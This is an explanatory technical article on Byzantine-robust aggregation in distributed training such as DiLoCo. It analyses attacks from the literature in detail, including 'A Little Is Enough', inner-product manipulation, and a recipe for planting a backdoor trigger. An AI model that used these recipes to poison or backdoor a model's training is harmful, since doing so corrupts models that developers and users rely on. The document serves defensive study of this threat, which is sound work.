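# Attacks hidden in the spread of honest updates when training synchronizes rarely

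## What do workers send when they synchronize rarely, and how is it combined?

Distributed training splits the work of training one neural network among many computers, called workers. Each worker holds a copy of the model, uses its own share of the data to compute how the model should change, and sends the proposed change to an aggregator, which merges all the proposals into a single update. A company that owns every machine has little reason to suspect these messages, but when several parties contribute hardware, some workers may send updates that damage the model. Computer scientists call such workers Byzantine, whether they are broken or malicious, and assume no limit on what they may send.

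Crude sabotage is fairly easy to filter out, but a careful saboteur can hide by sending an update that is no further from the average than honest updates are. How much damage such an update can do depends on how much honest updates differ from one another, which depends on what the workers send and how often.

### One round of DiLoCo

In ordinary data-parallel training the workers send a gradient at every step. A gradient is a vector with one number per model parameter, and it points in the direction in which the model's error rises fastest. All workers compute it for the same model on different batches of data, the aggregator averages the results, and the model moves a small step the opposite way. This needs fast links between the machines. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed a method for language models whose workers sit in poorly connected clusters. One round goes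 like this:

1. Every worker copies the shared model θ.
2. Each worker i takes H steps on its own data with AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, and arrives at its own model θᵢ. The usual H in the paper is 500.
3. Each worker sends the difference Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ. This is the pseudo-gradient, which the DiLoCo papers call the outer gradient.
4. The aggregator takes the plain average Δ of all the pseudo-gradients.
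5. An outer optimizer treats Δ as if it were a gradient and moves the shared model. Douillard and colleagues use Nesterov momentum, which adds a decaying memory of earlier rounds, with a learning rate of 0.7 and a momentum of 0.9.

All workers then receive the new shared model and start the next round. If H = 1 and plain gradient descent replaces AdamW, the procedure becomes ordinary data-parallel training.

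In the main experiment, eight workers trained a 150-million-parameter model for 64,000 steps each, in 128 rounds, and reached a perplexity of 15.02 (a measure of how badly a model predicts text; lower is better). Data-parallel training on the same amount of data exchanged gradients 64,000 times and did slightly worse, at 15.30. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, mostly used H = 30 and applied the method to models with up to 10 billion parameters.

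Only the first of the H steps in a pseudo-gradient starts from the shared model. After that, each worker follows its own path, and AdamW rescales every parameter's step. Charles and colleagues point out that the result is generally not the gradient of any function. They also clip the gradients inside each worker to a length of 1 but leave the outer gradients unclipped, so nothing in their method limits the length of what a worker sends. The outer momentum then carries each round's average into later rounds. With the settings above, one round's average eventually moves the model by 0.7 / (1 − 0.9) = 7 times its own length, unless later rounds offset it.

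### Why one worker can ruin a plain average

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single malicious worker can make the average of all updates equal any vector. To make the average equal U, the worker sends n·U minus the sum of the other workers' updates, where n is the total number of workers. The same attack works on weighted averages with any fixed, nonzero weights.

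For example, seven workers train a model with one parameter. Six honest workers send 0.5, 0.7, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.5, which average 1.0. The seventh, malicious worker sends 7·(−1) − 6 = −13. This makes the average of all seven −1, so the model moves in the opposite direction from the honest average.

### Rules that replace the average

Robust aggregation rules limit the influence of outlying updates. The five below appear throughout the literature and are shown for n = 7 workers, of which b = 1 is malicious.

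- The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately and takes the middle one of the values that the workers propose. In the example that is 1.0.
- The trimmed mean also works parameter by parameter, but drops the b largest and the b smallest values and averages the rest. Without −13 and 1.5 the average is 0.9.
- Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its n − b − 2 nearest neighbours, and keeps only the update with the lowest score. The winner here is 1.1, with a score of 0.34 against 0.39 for both 1.0 and 1.2.
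- The geometric median is the point whose summed distance to all the updates is smallest. In one dimension it coincides with the ordinary median, so it gives 1.0 again.
- Bulyan runs another rule repeatedly to collect n − 2b updates, and then averages, for each parameter, the n − 4b values nearest to the median of that collection. On top of the geometric median it collects the five values from 0.5 to 1.2 and averages the last three of them, which gives 1.1.

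In *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) designed Bulyan for models with very many parameters, where an update can be badly wrong in a few parameters and still look close to the other updates in total distance. They claim that Bulyan shrinks the attacker's leeway in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of parameters. Later descriptions give different set sizes. The sizes above follow *FedGraM* (2025), while *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives n − 2b − 2 and n − 4b − 2.

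Sending −13 has little effect on any of the five rules. Suppose instead that the malicious worker sends 0.5, the same as the lowest honest value. The median and the trimmed mean don't change, but Krum now picks 0.7, because the extra neighbour lowers that update's score to 0.33. So a value inside the honest range moved Krum further from the honest average than −13 did. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed the median and the trimmed mean in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, and likewise warned that moderate values, which are hard to detect, can still reduce performance a lot.

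### How much honest updates differ

The honest spread is the root-mean-square distance of the honest updates from their own average. With G = n − b honest workers and average m, its square is

spread² = (1/G) · Σ ‖xᵢ − m‖², summed over the honest workers.

For the six honest values above it is 0.33.

Some of this spread is sampling noise, because each worker draws random training examples. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024) uses σ² for an upper bound on the expected squared distance between the gradient on one random example and the worker's own expected gradient. The rest of the spread comes from heterogeneity, meaning that workers with different data have different expected gradients. The bound ζ² limits the average squared distance of those expected gradients from their mean. If both bounds hold with equality and each of the G honest workers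 sends a single one-example gradient of the same model, the expected squared spread is ζ² + (1 − 1/G)·σ². Larger batches shrink the noise term but not ζ². Over H local steps, both contributions to the spread accumulate, and so does the average update.

Douillard and colleagues trained with text divided among the workers at random, and also with heterogeneous data, where the text was clustered by content so that each worker saw its own kind. With eight workers, the final perplexities were close, at 15.08 for the random division and 15.02 for the clusters. But disagreement that a run can absorb when every worker is honest would also give a saboteur cover, so this result should not be taken as evidence of security. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) describes heterogeneity as camouflage because the aggregator cannot easily tell a malicious worker from an honest one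 with unusual data.

The same spread matters more when the average update is short. The spread-to-mean ratio s is the honest spread divided by the length of the average honest update, which in the example is 0.33 / 1.0 = 0.33. If every honest update doubled in length, the spread would also double and s would not change. *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) uses nearly the same quantity, the variance-to-norm ratio, with the true gradient in place of the observed average.

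### What a robustness guarantee allows

Allouah and colleagues put the known rules on one scale in their 2023 paper. A rule A is (n, b, κ)-robust if, for any vectors x₁, …, xₙ and any group S of n − b of them with average m(S),

‖A(x₁, …, xₙ) − m(S)‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) · Σ ‖xᵢ − m(S)‖², summed over S.

The condition covers every possible group S because any of them could be the honest one. When S is the honest group, the right-hand side is κ times the squared honest spread. The rule's output can therefore be at most √κ spreads from the honest average, whatever the malicious workers send. The appendix of *Fixing by Mixing* derives a κ for each of four rules, and the table applies these values to the example.

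| Rule | κ | κ for n = 7, b = 1 | Error the guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 6b/(n−2b) · (1 + b/(n−2b)) | 1.44 | 0.39 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4(1 + b/(n−2b))² | 5.76 | 0.78 |
| Geometric median | 4(1 + b/(n−2b))² | 5.76 | 0.78 |
| Krum (variant with one more neighbour) | 6(1 + b/(n−2b)) | 7.2 | 0.88 |

These are upper bounds, and the actual errors in the example were much smaller. The bounds may also be loose, because *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) has since tightened those for Krum. It also gives the first robustness proof for MultiKrum, a popular extension that averages several low-scoring updates.

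However, no rule can reduce κ to zero. Suppose n − b workers send 0 and b workers send 1. If the workers sending 0 are the honest group, the honest spread is zero and the rule must output 0. But the b malicious workers could instead be among those sending 0. The rule receives the same values, so it still outputs 0, although the honest average is now b/(n−b). Dividing the squared difference between the output and this average by the squared spread of the honest group gives b/(n−2b), so κ can't be smaller than this. With seven workers, one of them malicious, κ is at least 0.2, which corresponds to an error of 0.15 in the example.

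For Krum and both medians, the floor is worse because κ stays above 1/3 even when the malicious share is tiny. For example, suppose half of a large group of honest workers send −1 and half send +1, so their average is 0 and their spread is 1. One malicious worker sending +1 creates a majority there, and all three rules return +1, a full spread away from the honest average. The trimmed mean does better here because its κ shrinks with b/n.

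All of these guarantees state the allowed error as a multiple of the spread among honest updates. A saboteur can do damage without breaking a guarantee by using up the error it allows, and any attack that hides among honest updates does this. Longer training does not undo the damage. For workers that send exact gradients at every step, the 2023 analysis bounds the final squared gradient by 4κζ², which does not shrink with training, plus a term that vanishes as training goes on.

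Whether the allowed error can reverse the direction of training depends on s. The error is at most √κ·s times the length of the honest average, so the aggregate still points at least partly in the honest direction as long as √κ·s is below 1. In the example, the trimmed mean has √κ·s = 0.39, so no single message could reverse the aggregate. The original analysis of Krum is stricter. For seven workers, one of them malicious, it requires s to be below about 0.24, which the example fails. Guerraoui and colleagues stress that such conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so failing one does not by itself prove that an attack can succeed.

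### What the attacker can do

In the standard threat model, used by Blanchard and colleagues, up to b of the n workers can send anything, and only the aggregator is trusted. The number b must be below n/2, since otherwise the malicious workers could pass for the honest group. Some aggregation rules have stricter limits. Krum requires n > 2b + 2 and Bulyan requires n ≥ 4b + 3, so with eight workers, as in DiLoCo's main experiment, Krum tolerates two malicious workers and Bulyan one.

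The malicious workers also know the aggregation rule and see every honest update before they choose their own. This is a worst-case assumption, but a less informed attacker in DiLoCo can still learn what an honest update looks like. It receives the shared model each round, like every worker, and can run the H steps honestly on its own data. Each worker it controls yields one sample of an honest update, and these samples are most useful when all workers draw on similar data.

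A defence that withstands one malicious worker can fail when two collude. Blanchard and colleagues showed this for a rule that selects the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. One malicious worker sends a vector so remote that it drags the overall average far from the honest group. The other sends that displaced average, and the rule selects it. Krum ignores distant updates when scoring each update, to block this attack.

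Attackers also have different goals. Some want to stop training or make the model worse. The formal results address this goal by bounding how far the final model is from a point where the honest workers' average loss has zero gradient. Other attackers want to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen. A backdoor can leave the honest workers' average loss almost unchanged, so an aggregation rule may meet its guarantee and still let one through.

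## How does "A Little Is Enough" hide a harmful shift among honest updates?

A robust aggregation rule tolerates errors up to a fixed multiple of the honest spread, so a saboteur who can estimate the spread knows roughly how large an error it can introduce. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) builds an attack on this. Earlier attacks made large changes to at least some parameters, and the defences looked for such changes. This attack instead changes every parameter by a small amount, and the attacker needs no access to the honest workers' data. The attack does need honest workers to disagree, and the abstract of the paper's conference version states that the variance between the workers' gradients must be high enough.

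### The recipe

The attack treats each parameter separately.

1. The malicious workers first train honestly on their own data. From their b results the attacker computes, for every parameter j, the mean μⱼ and the standard deviation σⱼ. If all workers draw on similar data, these numbers describe the honest workers too.
2. The attacker counts how many honest workers it needs on its side. A majority of n workers is n/2 + 1, rounded down, so it is short of a majority by q = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − b workers.
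3. It picks a value so far from the mean that only about q honest workers should lie further out. If honest values follow a normal distribution, a standard table gives this distance as a number z of standard deviations.
4. Every malicious worker sends μⱼ + zσⱼ for every parameter.

The b identical malicious values and the q honest values beyond them form a majority, so the median is at least as far from the honest mean as the malicious value is.

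In the 2019 preprint, workers send their trained parameters rather than gradients. They all start the round from the same shared model, so subtracting that model from each message doesn't change the distances between messages or their standard deviations. The recipe therefore works unchanged on pseudo-gradients.

The preprint's own example has 24 malicious workers among 50. A majority is 26, so the attacker needs q = 2 honest workers. The preprint then looks up the z below which a share (n − q)/n = 48/50 = 0.96 of a normal distribution lies, and gets 1.75. But this fraction counts all 50 workers as candidates for lying further out, and 24 of them are the attacker's own. One of the NeurIPS reviews of *A Little Is Enough* (2019) restates the constraint with only the honest workers in the count:

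Φ(z) ≤ (n − b − q)/(n − b),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. For the example this gives 24/26 = 0.923 and z = 1.43.

Correcting z from 1.75 to 1.43 roughly doubles the share of parameters in which the attacker fully controls the median. With 26 independent honest values, at least two lie beyond 1.75 standard deviations in only about 28% of the parameters, while at least two lie beyond 1.43 in about 60%. Even 60% is less than the "high probability" stated in the preprint. In the remaining parameters, the median moves towards the malicious value but doesn't reach it.

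### Why trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan let it through

Baruch and colleagues tested a version of the trimmed mean that averages the n − 2b values nearest to the median. With 24 malicious workers among 50, it averages only two values. Where the malicious workers control the median, both values come from those workers, and the output is exactly μⱼ + zσⱼ. The version from the previous section, which drops the 24 largest and 24 smallest values, keeps the same two.

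Krum compares whole updates, so the total length of the shift matters. Each parameter moves by zσⱼ, and the squared honest spread is the sum of all the σⱼ². If the attacker's estimates are right, the malicious update therefore lies z times the honest spread away from the honest average. In a model with a million parameters, each with a standard deviation of 0.001, a shift with z = 1 changes every parameter by only 0.001 but has a total length of 1. The shift is z·s times as long as the average honest update, where s is the spread-to-mean ratio, so it can be longer than that average if s is large.

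An honest update is also about one spread away from the average, but in its own random direction. The mean squared distance between two honest updates is slightly more than twice the squared spread, while between the malicious update and an honest one it is 1 + z² times the squared spread. For any z below 1, the malicious update is therefore closer on average to the honest updates than they are to one another, and Krum, which favours updates close to others, tends to select it. Colluding workers can use a somewhat larger z if they send identical copies, because the distance between those copies is zero.

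Baruch and colleagues ran Bulyan with Krum as the inner rule. With 51 workers, 12 of them malicious, Krum selects 27 updates in the first stage. All 12 malicious updates can be among them, which raises their share from 24% to 44%. The second stage then keeps only the three values nearest to the median. The z formula gives 1.11 for 12 malicious workers among 27, compared with 0.36 for 12 among 51, so the first stage makes the second easier to attack. El Mhamdi and colleagues designed Bulyan against an attacker that concentrates its damage in a few parameters, but this attack spreads the damage over all of them.

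### How much room a small pool leaves

The value of z depends mostly on how close the malicious workers are to a majority. The table applies the final formula to several pools.

| Workers (n) | Malicious (b) | Honest workers needed (q) | (n−b−q)/(n−b) | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24 | 2 | 24/26 | 1.43 |
| 51 | 12 | 14 | 25/39 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 20 | 31 | 49/80 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 4 | 2 | 4/6 | 0.43 |
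| 10 | 2 | 4 | 4/8 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 4 | 3/7 | −0.18 |

The last two rows are typical of a DiLoCo run, and they leave no room for the attack. Two malicious workers among ten need half of the honest workers to lie beyond their value, which only happens at the mean. The same is true of two malicious workers in any pool with an even number of workers. A single malicious worker among eight gets a negative z, so it can't expect to control the median from any point beyond the mean. A larger pool with the same malicious share allows a slightly larger shift, since z is 0.29 for 20 malicious workers among 100 and 0 for 2 among 10. But at a 20% share, z stays below 0.32 however large the pool becomes.

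Small pools also make the first step of the recipe harder. Two malicious workers have only two samples to estimate each standard deviation from. A single worker has one sample, so it cannot compute a standard deviation unless it repeats its H local steps on other data. At H = 500, each repeat takes as much computation as a full round.

A pool of ten is still vulnerable, because malicious workers can move the median without controlling it. The formula gives only the furthest point at which they can expect to control it. If two of the ten workers send values above all the honest ones, the median falls between the fifth and sixth of the eight honest values. For normally distributed values, that is on average 0.31 standard deviations above the honest mean.

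Krum is more vulnerable because it does not use a median. By the distance argument above, one malicious worker among eight that sees the honest updates can expect Krum to select its update at any z below 1, so the formula's −0.18 does not protect an aggregator that uses Krum.

Some later experiments set z by hand. *FedSECA* (2024) reports that the value computed from the number of participants was ineffective in a cross-silo setting, where a small number of organisations train together, and uses a value slightly above 1. *A Mirror Descent-Based Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Distributed Gradient Descent* (2024) uses z = 1.5 with 30% malicious workers and finds that the trimmed mean and Krum lose much of their accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For a 30% share, the formula gives less than 0.57 regardless of the total number of workers. Attack strength can therefore differ severalfold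 between two tests of "A Little Is Enough", so z is the first thing to check when comparing them.

### What the attack did in experiments

Baruch and colleagues trained two small image classifiers with 51 workers: a network with about 80,000 parameters for MNIST, and one with about a million parameters that sorted the colour photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes. They split the data at random, so heterogeneity was not a factor. Without an attack, the models reached 96.1% accuracy on MNIST and 59.6% on CIFAR-10.

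To find out how large a shift has to be, they first let all 51 workers send shifted parameters and averaged the results.

| Shift in every parameter (z) | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.1% | 59.6% |
| 0.5 | 89.0% | 28.4% |
| 1 | 82.4% | 20.9% |
| 1.5 | 77.8% | 17.5% |

A shift of half a standard deviation halved the accuracy on CIFAR-10. Baruch and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to the workers' disagreement about the right direction, which soon fades on the easy task but persists on the harder one, where the attacker can exploit it.

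"A Little Is Enough" then compares the aggregation rules when only some of the workers are malicious. On MNIST, with 12 malicious workers and z = 1.5, Krum did worst, then Bulyan, then the trimmed mean, and the plain average did best. The order was the same on CIFAR-10, with about ten malicious workers and z = 1. The CIFAR-10 losses are percentages of the original accuracy, since a loss of 66 percentage points from 59.6% would be impossible. The last column below is a rough calculation of how far each rule's output moves, assuming that honest values are normally distributed and that all ten malicious updates enter Bulyan's collection.

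| Rule | Relative loss | Resulting accuracy | Approximate shift of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 43% | 0.2σ |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% | 0.5σ |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% | 0.8σ |
| Krum | 66% | 20% | 1σ |

The plain average does better than the robust rules because it dilutes the shift. If 10 of 51 workers each shift their updates by one standard deviation, the average moves by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The robust rules discard some of the honest updates and keep the malicious ones, which look more central, and Krum keeps only malicious ones. Krum's accuracy of 20% is almost the same as in the earlier test where every worker was malicious. In further runs on CIFAR-10, a malicious share of just 5% reduced Krum's accuracy by 33%.

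Plain averaging has no protection against a single huge update, so Baruch and colleagues suggest a mixed attack for an attacker that does not know which aggregation rule is in use. One malicious worker sends a huge update in case the aggregator averages, and the others send the hidden shift.

The experiments used larger shifts than the formula allows. The paper justifies z = 1.5 as a cautious reduction from 1.75, but 1.75 is the value for 24 malicious workers among 50. For the MNIST test, with 12 malicious workers among 51, the final formula gives 0.36, and even the preprint's fraction, which allows a larger shift, gives only 0.60. The results therefore show that the attack also works well outside the range where the theory of the controlled median applies, but they don't confirm that theory. The attack works there partly because the malicious values push the median up through the honest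 values without becoming the median themselves.

One NeurIPS reviewer called the experiments oversimplified and asked for a rule that predicts when the attack breaks a given defence. Another noticed that the submission did not say whether the 12 malicious workers had used only their own data. Unless they had, the experiments do not support the claim that the attack needs only limited knowledge. In its summary of the reviews, NeurIPS judged the attack strong but asked for a clearer threat model.

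Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, tested a shift within the formula's limit on a group closer in size to a DiLoCo pool. Ten workers, four of them malicious, trained a deeper image network on CIFAR-10 and exchanged gradients at every step. The malicious workers shifted by 0.3 standard deviations, less than the 0.43 in the table above. Honest gradients alone would have given 91.7% accuracy. Under the attack, the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum all ended at 21% to 22%. Four malicious workers out of ten are more than Krum tolerates, but with three it still reached only 22.4%. The coordinate-wise median did badly in this setup under every attack, even mild ones, so its result is weak evidence. The results for Krum and the geometric median are more informative, because both reached about 83% when the malicious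 workers merely trained on wrong labels.

The ten workers each computed gradients from only ten images at a time, so their updates were very noisy. The shift was small compared with the spread of the updates, but with this much noise, the spread can be many times larger than the average gradient.

### Planting a backdoor inside the same range

An attack that ruins a model's accuracy is easy to notice, because whoever runs the training can measure it. Baruch and colleagues therefore consider backdoors the more interesting goal. Their second attack searches within the range μⱼ ± zσⱼ instead of going straight to its edge.

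The attacker starts from the estimated mean parameters and trains them on two objectives at once. The first, with weight α, rewards the desired output on the backdoor inputs. The second, with weight 1 − α, penalises distance from the original parameters, measured as the sum over all parameters of the squared change divided by (zσⱼ)². Parameters that vary more across workers can therefore move further for the same penalty. The attacker then clips any parameter outside the range to the nearest edge, and all malicious workers send the result.

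The tests again used 12 malicious workers among 51, with α and z both at 0.2, and the final formula allows a z of up to 0.36. In the first version, the backdoor was meant to make the model misclassify a single image, and the model did so more than 95% of the time. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on MNIST, and from 59.6% to between 54.2% and 58.4% on CIFAR-10, depending on the rule.

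In the second version, the trigger was a bright 5-by-5-pixel square in the corner of an image, and the attacker wanted the model to classify any image with the square as class 0. The success rate is the share of these images that the model classified as class 0.

| Rule | MNIST accuracy | MNIST backdoor success | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 96.0% | 36.9% | 59.1% | 7.3% |
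| Trimmed mean | 95.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 80.7% |
| Bulyan | 95.3% | 99.9% | 51.9% | 84.3% |
| Krum | 95.2% | 100% | 52.5% | 95.1% |

Hardly anyone would notice the loss of accuracy on MNIST. The loss on CIFAR-10 is visible next to a clean run, but someone training a new model has no clean run to compare it with. Plain averaging resisted the square trigger only at this setting. When the attacker raised z to 1 and α to 0.5 on MNIST, the averaged model classified every triggered image as the attacker wanted and kept 95.6% accuracy on normal ones.

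### A constant push that need not oppose training

The attack that lowers accuracy adds zσⱼ with the same sign to every parameter in every round, regardless of the direction of the honest workers' updates. *FedSECA* subtracts the shift instead, which hides it equally well because the normal distribution is symmetric.

Whether the shift opposes the honest average m depends on the sum of mⱼσⱼ over all parameters. If positive and negative entries of m roughly balance, the sum is close to zero and the shift is nearly perpendicular to the honest direction. If the aggregator then outputs the malicious update in full, the cosine of the angle between this output and the honest average is 1/√(1 + z²s²). With z = 0.3 and s = 10, the cosine is 0.32, so the model still makes its normal progress along the honest direction but moves three times as far perpendicular to it.

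The sideways movement does harm because it never cancels. Sampling noise changes direction each round, so its sum over T rounds grows only like √T, as Allen-Zhu and colleagues point out, while the malicious shift grows like T. This helps explain how a shift of 0.3 spreads could ruin Krum, even though Krum normally selects an honest gradient a full spread away from the average and still trains a usable model. DiLoCo's outer momentum adds up successive rounds, so it would build up a constant shift in the same way.

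In any single round, the malicious values look like a plausible draw from the honest distribution, so a rule that uses only that round has little evidence against them. Defences that also use earlier rounds exploit the fact that the disguise holds only within each round. The shift's constant sign also makes the attack less effective than it could be, because an attacker that knows the honest average can shift the same distance directly against it.

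## How can a malicious update reverse the direction of training?

A training step helps the honest workers only if it points roughly the same way as their average update. The inner product measures this by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. It is positive when the angle between the vectors is below 90 degrees and negative when the angle is larger.

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, pointed out that the usual guarantees limit only the distance between a rule's output and the honest average. When that average is small, an output can be close to it and still point in the opposite direction. If the honest average is 10, any output within 0.2 of it is positive. If the average is 0.1, an output of −0.1 is also within 0.2 but moves the model the wrong way. They call attacks that exploit this gap "inner-product manipulation". They don't dispute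 the earlier guarantees but propose a stricter standard, under which a rule's expected output must never have a negative inner product with the true gradient.

The malicious workers compute the honest average m and all send −ε·m, where ε is a positive number. The distance from this update to m is (1 + ε)/s times the honest spread, where s is the spread-to-mean ratio. With ε = 0.1, the distance is 2.2 spreads at s = 0.5 but only 0.37 spreads at s = 3. Honest updates lie about one spread from m, so at s = 3 the reversed update is closer to m than a typical honest one.

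A plain average dilutes the attack, so with b malicious workers and G honest ones, it changes direction only if ε is larger than G/b. For two malicious workers among ten, G/b is 4. The output of a robust rule can change direction at much smaller values of ε, but the best ε for the attacker depends on the rule.

### Pushing the median past zero

Xie and colleagues give an example with one parameter. Three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1. Two malicious workers send −4 and −2. The median of the five values is −0.1, so the model moves in the wrong direction.

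A large ε ensures that the malicious values lie beyond all the honest ones, on the side opposite to the honest average. This has no drawback for the attacker, because the median depends only on the order of the values. But the attacker doesn't need such extreme values, since two copies of −0.1 would give the same median. Each malicious update would then be identical to an honest one. The plain average of those five values would be 0.02, which still has the right sign.

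The median theorem in *Fall of Empires* covers the worst case, in which the honest workers outnumber the malicious ones by one. All honest gradients have the same expected value g, and each of their coordinates has a standard deviation of at least σ. The theorem states that the attacker can reverse the expected median if every coordinate of g is smaller in size than σ/√(G − 1). The proof has three steps:

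1. In each coordinate where g is positive, the malicious workers send a value below all the honest ones. Where g is negative, they send a value above them.
2. With b malicious values on one side and b + 1 honest ones, the median is the most extreme honest value on that side.
3. The smallest of G numbers lies at least their standard deviation divided by √(G − 1) below their mean. If the mean is positive but smaller than this, the smallest number is negative.

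In the example, the standard deviation is 0.163 and G is 3, so the smallest value must lie at least 0.115 below the mean of 0.1.

The third step holds if σ is computed from the values that honest workers send, but it may not hold if σ is taken from the underlying distribution. Suppose that a coordinate of an honest gradient is 0 in 99% of batches and 1 in the rest. Its mean is 0.01 and σ is about 0.1, so with 13 honest workers the limit is 0.029 and the condition holds. But no honest value is negative, so no attack can make the median negative. The theorem therefore needs an extra assumption that rules out rare, large outliers.

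The theorem's limit is too low for normally distributed values. With 13 honest workers, the limit is 0.29σ, but the smallest of 13 normal values lies on average 1.67σ below the mean. The attacker can therefore reverse coordinates almost six times as large as the limit.

A smaller malicious share moves the median much less. Two malicious workers among ten move it by about 0.31σ on average, so they can reverse only coordinates smaller than that.

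### Getting Krum to select the reversed update

Krum outputs one of the updates it receives, so the attack works only if Krum selects a malicious one. It rejects updates far from the others, which is why it is vulnerable to a small ε and not to a large one. A single malicious update is closer to the honest updates than they are to one another if it lies within about one spread of their average, so ε has to be below roughly s − 1. At s = 3, even a full reversal (ε = 1) is well below this limit. When s is below 1, Krum is unlikely to select an update from a single malicious worker, but colluding workers can still succeed by sending identical copies.

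A second example by Xie and colleagues shows this. Six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, which average 0.22, and three malicious workers send −0.1. With nine workers, Krum scores each value against its four nearest neighbours. Each malicious value is identical to two of its neighbours and scores 0.0244. The lowest-scoring honest value is 0, with a score of 0.0304, so Krum outputs −0.1. Here s is only 0.84. The median of the same nine values is 0.02, which has the same sign as the honest average.

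The Krum theorem makes four assumptions:

- There are n = 2b + 3 workers, so b is the largest number of malicious workers that Krum allows.
- Every honest update lies no further from m than the length of m, which also means that s is at most 1.
- Any two honest updates are at least as far apart as the length of the malicious update, ε‖m‖.
- The number of honest workers G is larger than 2(ε + 2)²/ε² + 2.

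Under these assumptions Krum outputs −ε·m. Each malicious update has b − 1 copies at distance zero, so only two honest neighbours add to its score. Both lie within (2 + ε)‖m‖ of it, so the score is at most 2(2 + ε)²‖m‖². An honest update's score counts G − 2 neighbours, none closer than ε‖m‖, so it is at least (G − 2)ε²‖m‖². As the pool grows, this lower bound rises while the upper bound on the malicious score stays the same.

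The last assumption requires more than 20 honest workers for ε = 1 and more than 884 for ε = 0.1. These assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, since the attack also succeeds in the example with nine workers, which violates all of them except the first. The theorem is mainly interesting because it applies when s is at most 1. An attacker that controls almost half of the pool can reverse Krum even when the honest workers mostly agree.

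In a DiLoCo run, an attacker that can't see the other workers' pseudo-gradients can send −ε times its own honest result. If all workers draw on similar data, this result is the expected update plus noise. Setting ε = 0.1 also shrinks the noise to about a tenth of the spread, so the message stays close to the honest average when s is large.

The malicious update is hidden only from checks based on distance, and a simple check of lengths would find it. At s = 3, a typical honest update is about 3.2 times as long as the average of the honest updates, because most of its length is disagreement that cancels out in the average. The malicious update −0.1·m is about 32 times shorter than a typical honest update. The attacker could add random noise to restore the length, but the update would then lose its advantage in Krum's scores.

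### What happened in the experiments

Xie and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, each computing gradients from 50 images at a time. They trained normally at first, then replaced some workers with malicious ones, for example at the 100th pass through the data. They repeated each experiment ten times.

| Rule | Malicious workers | ε | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
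| Coordinate-wise median | 12 | 10 | Training fails |
| Coordinate-wise median | 12 | 0.1 | Training fails |
| Coordinate-wise median | 12 | 0 | Progress stops |
| Coordinate-wise median | 12 | −10 | Training succeeds |
| Krum | 11 | 0.1, 0.5 or 1 | Training fails |
| Krum | 11 | 10 | Training succeeds |

The malicious workers cause the result for ε = 0 by sending only zeros. With 12 zeros among 25 values, the median for a coordinate is exactly zero unless all 13 honest workers agree on its sign, which rarely happens because their gradients are noisy.

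The results for Krum fit the distance argument. If all honest updates are about equally far apart, Krum can select one of 11 identical malicious copies among 25 updates from up to about 3.5 spreads away. An attack with ε = 1 then needs s above 0.6, and one with ε = 10 needs s above 3.2.

Earlier tests had missed both weaknesses. Blanchard and colleagues had tried the reversed gradient against Krum, but they scaled it up to a large length, and Krum rejects gradients that long. Yin and colleagues had tested the median with malicious workers that trained on wrong labels. Xie and colleagues think this probably put the malicious values on both sides of the honest ones, where they partly cancel out.

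Nearly half of the workers were malicious in both CIFAR-10 tests, but *Fixing by Mixing* reports an MNIST test in which only 4 of 17 were. The honest workers had extremely different data from one another and sent running averages of their gradients. The table gives the model's highest accuracy during 800 steps under optimised versions of inner-product manipulation and "A Little Is Enough". Without an attack, the model reached 98.0%.

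| Rule | Inner-product manipulation | A Little Is Enough |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.3% | 10.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 68.7% |
| Geometric median | 65.6% | 92.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 70.0% | 76.2% |

Krum did no better than guessing under either attack. Both medians lost far more accuracy to inner-product manipulation than to the other attack, as one would expect from an attack that directly opposes the honest average. The difference for the trimmed mean is too small to mean much, because its results under inner-product manipulation varied by about 17 percentage points between runs.

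### When a rule can guarantee the direction

A rule keeps the right direction whenever √κ·s is below 1, and this follows directly from its (n, b, κ)-robustness guarantee. For the rule's output R, the guarantee gives

‖R − m‖ ≤ √κ·s·‖m‖.

The inner product of R and m is ‖m‖² plus the inner product of R − m and m. That second term is most negative when R − m points directly against m, and then it equals −‖R − m‖·‖m‖. Therefore

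⟨R, m⟩ ≥ (1 − √κ·s)·‖m‖².

The right-hand side is positive if √κ·s is below 1. The definition of κ covers arbitrary vectors, so this condition applies to pseudo-gradients as well as gradients. For pseudo-gradients, it guarantees progress along the honest average, which may not point exactly downhill. Local steps can weaken this guarantee only by raising the relative spread s.

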